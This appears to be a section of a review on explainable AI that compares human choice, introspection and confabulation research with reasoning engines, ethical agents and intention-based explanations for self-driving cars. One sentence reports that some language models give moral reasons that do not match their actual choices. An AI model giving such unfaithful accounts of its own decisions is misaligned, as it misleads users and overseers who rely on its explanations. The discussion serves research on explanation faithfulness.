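Akrout and Steinbauer based their ethical agent on the idea that a reasoning engine imitates how people pick out the features that matter to a decision, and AUTO-DISCERN was designed to simulate a driver's mind. A machine may resemble a person by reaching the same decisions, by following the same steps to reach them, or by explaining them in the same style, and one kind of likeness does not guarantee another. Ethicists' answers matched GenEth's principles 88% of the time, which is evidence that the two reach similar decisions, but the ethicists may not have compared scores on a list of duties, as GenEth does.

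### Choosing by a few features

Research on everyday choices gives some support to the claim about process. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people choose 100 times between two homes to rent or two movies. Each option had nine listed attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers worked out which decision method best fitted each person's choices.

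The textbook method gives each option a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the option's rating on one attribute and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. A shortcut called take-the-best looks only at the most important attribute and considers the next one only if there is a tie. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example with three attributes:

| | Weight | Home A | Home B |
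|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
| Quiet | 0.3 | 2 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 4.5 | 6.4 |

Take-the-best selects Home A for its size, while the textbook method selects Home B.

Only 40% of the participants used the textbook method, and the others used shortcuts. About half of those choosing between homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing between movies. People therefore often decide by very few attributes, but how often depends on what they are choosing.

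Some of the machines decide similarly. Once the delivery agent has learned to rank rescuing above not pushing, the duty not to push doesn't affect its decision when the two conflict, just as the kitchen doesn't affect the choice in take-the-best. The hospital robot that adds up numerical support for each option is closer to the textbook method.

Morris and colleagues gave people a list of named attributes, whereas a driver has to find the relevant features in a scene, a task that AUTO-DISCERN leaves to an image detector. Choosing a home by its size also requires no chain of deductions. The experiments support the idea that people select a few critical features, but not that they reason from them as a reasoning engine does.

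### Recognition and deduction

Dual-process theories give deduction a limited place in human thinking. *XAI Framework of Reasoned Explanations*, a guide for developers, summarises the version associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which System 1 thinking is fast, intuitive and low-effort, while System 2 thinking is slow and analytical. The two systems only partly match AUTO-DISCERN's division between recognising a scene and deciding what to do, because System 1 also makes decisions. For example, a driver may brake at the sight of a ball without deducing anything.

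Experts often decide without comparing alternatives. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders and found that they usually recognised a fire as a familiar type and took the first workable action that came to mind. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of knowledge as automatic, acquired through practice and hard to put into words. It also cites evidence that people solve parts of some puzzles with explicit rules, so how much they rely on recognition or rules depends on the task.

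Classifiers may also recognise a whole more easily than its parts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) discusses an explanation of the label "bathroom" that cites a toilet, a shower, a countertop, a bathtub and a screen door. All five concepts were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A proof that infers a bathroom from a shower may therefore rest on a premise that is less certain than its conclusion.

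When people do make deductions, their accuracy depends on the content, because they judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. "Every bird lays eggs, and penguins lay eggs, so penguins are birds" sounds more convincing than the same argument with crocodiles in place of penguins. Neither argument is valid, and a reasoning engine would reject both.

Familiar words help too. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, gave 78 students short logic programs about family relations. Tarek Besold, who co-wrote the 2017 proposal, was on the team. The students understood the programs better when the rules used familiar names for the relations instead of meaningless symbols, although the choice of names makes no difference to a computer. For the hardest program, which defined "ancestor", students who recognised the relation answered an average of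 5.75 out of 7 questions correctly, compared with 3.08 for those who misidentified it. Few developers would want an engine to copy these human weaknesses, so it is useful partly because it differs from a person.

### What people know about their own choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their judgements. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper spontaneously gave position as a reason. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises their view that people explain their judgements with general theories, so an explanation is accurate if the theory happens to be correct and inaccurate if the real influence is not obvious.

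Morris and colleagues challenge this view. After making their choices, participants estimated how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation (1 is a perfect match) between these estimates and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. The correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 after excluding people who relied on one attribute, which is easy to report. Participants found it harder to say which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination, compared with 17% by guessing.

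The participants might have inferred their weights by looking back at their choices. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so the participants knew more about their weights than the observers inferred from the choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) found correlations similar to the best human ones in language models trained to report their own weights, although some models give moral reasons that do not match their choices.

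These conditions made it easier for people to know why they chose as they did, because the researchers had listed the attributes and told them in advance to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody had told the shoppers that position might matter. Both findings can be true because people can report how much they valued something they considered and still miss an influence that never occurred to them.

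### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues tested whether people would explain choices they had not made. Participants picked the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. They then received the photograph they had picked and explained their choice, but in three trials the experimenter used a card trick to give them the other photograph.

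According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by a feature that only the swapped face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons given for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in qualities such as certainty, specificity and emotion, so a listener could not have used these qualities to tell which explanations were false. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications involving consumer choices, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

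Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) that many people notice when their choice has been swapped but do not mention it. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and correctly identified 84% after the researchers revealed the manipulation. Their pupils widened when a swapped picture appeared, even when they said nothing, which suggests surprise. Ten people never mentioned a swap, and nine of them later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

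The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with faces, which Johansson and colleagues had used. The 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time but identified only 43% afterwards. Their pupils again widened at swapped pictures they had not reported, but they later recognised only 29% of those swaps, compared with more than 80% in the first experiment.

Even when people noticed the swap, their explanations were misleading. Eight of the ten who had never mentioned a swap said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. They may have been more aware of their own choices than Johansson's results suggested, but a listener would have learned nothing about what they had actually chosen.

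*People confabulate with high confidence* links people's invented reasons to choices that rest on weak internal evidence. This could explain why someone might defend a face they didn't choose but would probably send back a dish they didn't order. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers could identify the false reports only because they had an independent record of the original choices.

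### Reasons for moral judgements

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. He and his colleagues had interviewed roughly 30 students about stories, including one in which a brother and sister have sex once, in secret and with contraception. When students objected that the act would cause harm, the interviewer pointed to the details that ruled this out. Many students still condemned the act but admitted they could not say why.

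Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many people do not believe the story's claim that nobody is harmed, so harm may have been their real reason, which the interviewer refused to accept. The interviews show that people can hold a moral view without being able to defend it, but not that their reasons never influence their judgements.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) examined choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Most participants thought that if-then rules or weights best described their method. When interviewers asked about the weights, people could say which features mattered more, but not by how much. Their reasons for individual decisions revealed more than their descriptions of a general method. This is one argument for GenEth, which derives a principle from ethicists' verdicts on cases.

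### An engine that explains after the fact

In the 2017 design, a network chooses a label and the engine then explains it with general statements about the domain. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices in much the same way. A shopper who chose a pair of stockings because it was on the right might say it felt softer, since softness is a sensible reason to prefer a pair. An engine with rules about fabric but none about position could give the same false explanation. The design's explanations may therefore be unreliable for the same reason people's are.

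A developer could adapt the choice-blindness experiment to such a system by giving the engine a label that the classifier did not output. If the engine proves this label as readily as the classifier's own, its proofs reveal little about the classifier. If it finds no proof for the substituted label, the developer still needs an erasure test to check the proof of the classifier's label.

A reasoning engine that makes the decision itself keeps an independent record of how it did so, which people lack. AUTO-DISCERN can therefore list the rules behind a lane change without guessing at them afterwards. This difference lets it explain that part of its behaviour more reliably than a person could.

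### What people expect from an explanation

In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that everyday explanations are selective, contrastive and social. People mention a few of the many causes, explain why one thing happened rather than another, and adapt the explanation to the listener. Someone who asks why a car braked probably wants to know why it did not change lanes instead, and "there was a cyclist in the left lane" is enough.

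A full proof tree does not have this form. AUTO-DISCERN's printout, for example, lists every condition that might have prevented a lane change. Merhout and Inclezan's nurse scheduler comes closer, because it compares the actual schedule with the one the user asks about.

In *Evidence Humans Provide When Explaining Data-Labeling Decisions*, 75 participants labelled 20 photographs and explained their labels. They often named objects or attributes but rarely explained how these combined to support the label. Such explanations resemble the output of what Doran and colleagues call a comprehensible system, which emits symbols and leaves the reasoning to the user. However, 26% of the explanations mentioned concepts that were not in the picture, which suggests that people draw on background knowledge, as a reasoning engine does.

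### Explaining an agent by its purposes

People usually explain one another's deliberate actions by citing intentions. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a way to do this for self-driving cars. A program observes a car and builds a graph of the situations it encounters. The probability that the car takes action a in situation s and ends up in situation s′ is

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

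The developer then lists desires the car might have, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The car's intention to fulfil a desire is the total probability of all the paths through the graph that lead to fulfilling it. If the car stops when another vehicle cuts in, the program might explain that the car had a strong intention to avoid a collision.

This number combines what the car tries to do with what it is able to do. Suppose that two cars approach a pedestrian, with these invented probabilities:

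| | Car brakes | Braking succeeds | Intention | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless car on a dry road | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Careful car on an icy road | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Both cars have an intention of 0.4. Montese therefore proposes also calculating each car's potential intention, the highest value it could reach if it always chose the best action. The careless car's intention is much further below its potential intention than the other car's is.

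The measure can still mistake a side effect for a purpose. If a car regularly stops at a red light outside a bakery and the developer has listed "stop outside the bakery" as a desire, the car will appear to intend to stop there. A test like the one by Ward and colleagues, which changes the situation to see whether the behaviour changes, could distinguish the two.

The program resembles people in its style of explanation. It infers purposes from behaviour, as observers did in the experiments by Morris and colleagues. Those observers knew less than the people who had made the choices. *Explaining Agent Intentions* reports no test of whether users find the explanations helpful.

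### Learning from a machine's rules

Muggleton and colleagues tested whether people could use rules that a machine had learned. They disguised the relation "grandparent" as a fact about invented chemicals and gave examples to 22 students and to Metagol, a program that learns logical rules. Only one student found the correct rules. The others then averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7, and 5.24 after reading Metagol's rules.

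Practice could explain some of this improvement, but 21 other students who read the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. The rules were useful, at least to students who already knew logic programming. The experiment also shows that the program and the students worked differently, since the program found a pattern that almost all the students had missed.

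Ai and colleagues found that such rules can also do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources, so that players would not recognise it. A program learned rules for winning from different positions, and the researchers turned these rules into words and pictures. In their main comparison, 29 people studied these explanations along with example positions, and another 29 saw only the positions and the correct moves. A "pair" in the table is two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty.

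| Position | Rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No clear effect |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better play |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, then reach a position that wins in two moves | Worse play |

Ai and colleagues conclude that a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and easier to apply than working out the answer directly. The rule for winning in one move saved no effort. The rule for winning in three moves had seven parts in full, but participants seemed able to absorb only two to four, judging by their own descriptions. This limit is tentative because the researchers estimated it from the same experiment it is supposed to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because many players already knew the game.

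The participants' descriptions also show how hard it is to put a skill into words. Participants who had studied the explanations wrote 60 accounts of their moves in the two-move positions. Only 11 were of high quality, and nine of those came from a small group of university students. A faithful proof tree with many steps could similarly overwhelm its users.

### Comparing explanations by people and programs

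Cara Widmer and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI* (2022), tested whether concept induction produces explanations that make sense to people. The program ECII took lists of the objects in two groups of photographs and proposed seven concepts that distinguish one group from the other. Barua reports that people found these concepts more meaningful than partly random ones but less accurate than concepts that people had chosen.

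Barua, Widmer and Hitzler then added GPT-4 to the comparison. They used the same 45 pairs of image groups and asked participants which of two lists better described what one group had and the other lacked. The results cover 265 people.

| Comparison | Preferred list | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| People and ECII | People | 83% |
| People and GPT-4 | People | 69% |
| GPT-4 and ECII | GPT-4 | 63% |

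The comparison favoured the human lists, because the people who wrote them had seen the photographs, while both programs worked only from the names of the objects. Some of the human concepts also nearly name the scene. For pictures of a food shop, the list included "grocery", "market" and "store", which would be poor reasons for a classifier to give for the label "supermarket".

The participants judged how well each list fitted the photographs, not whether it stated what a classifier had used. Their preferences therefore measure plausibility and similarity in style, not faithfulness. The length of an explanation also matters, since Ramaswamy found in a study with 125 people that they could reason with far fewer concepts than the hundreds or thousands that some explanations contain.

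### Agents modelled on human reasoning

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *Explaining Explaining*, want developers to build human-like reasoning into an agent from the start. They argue that explanations added to a black box afterwards may have no causal connection to its output. Their agents use machine learning for tasks such as movement, where users rarely need an explanation. The agents rely mainly on explicit knowledge and models of human thinking for interpretation, planning and decisions.

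In a demonstration, a man called Danny asks two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, to find the keys he lost in his apartment. The vehicle translates the request into concepts from its ontology. Its plan for finding a lost object requires knowing what the object is, what it looks like and where the owner last saw it. Danny has mentioned only his keys, so the vehicle asks for the other details. Panels on the screen show these steps, so an operator can see why the vehicle asked each question.

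The agents also adapt their language to the listener. A robot can tell another robot that the keys are north of the couch but tell Danny that they are behind it. This resembles the social side of human explanation, but the panels are far less selective than a person.

The panels display the steps the program takes, so they can be faithful to its explicit reasoning, but they do not cover how the robots move or search a room. Nirenburg and colleagues argue that generative AI will always be unexplainable, which seems too strong because researchers can already detect some concepts in a language model's activations. They also designed the robots on the principle that they should reason as people do, but did not compare the robots' reasoning with that of people looking for keys.

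The main drawback is the need for high-quality knowledge bases. Nirenburg and colleagues acknowledge this need but give no figures for the work involved. Their demonstration covers one search in a simulated apartment, where people had marked out the search zones in advance. A medical agent would need information about diseases, treatments and its listener. To tell a patient why an iron deficiency makes them tired, it would have to assess how much the patient understands, how much detail they want and how they are feeling.
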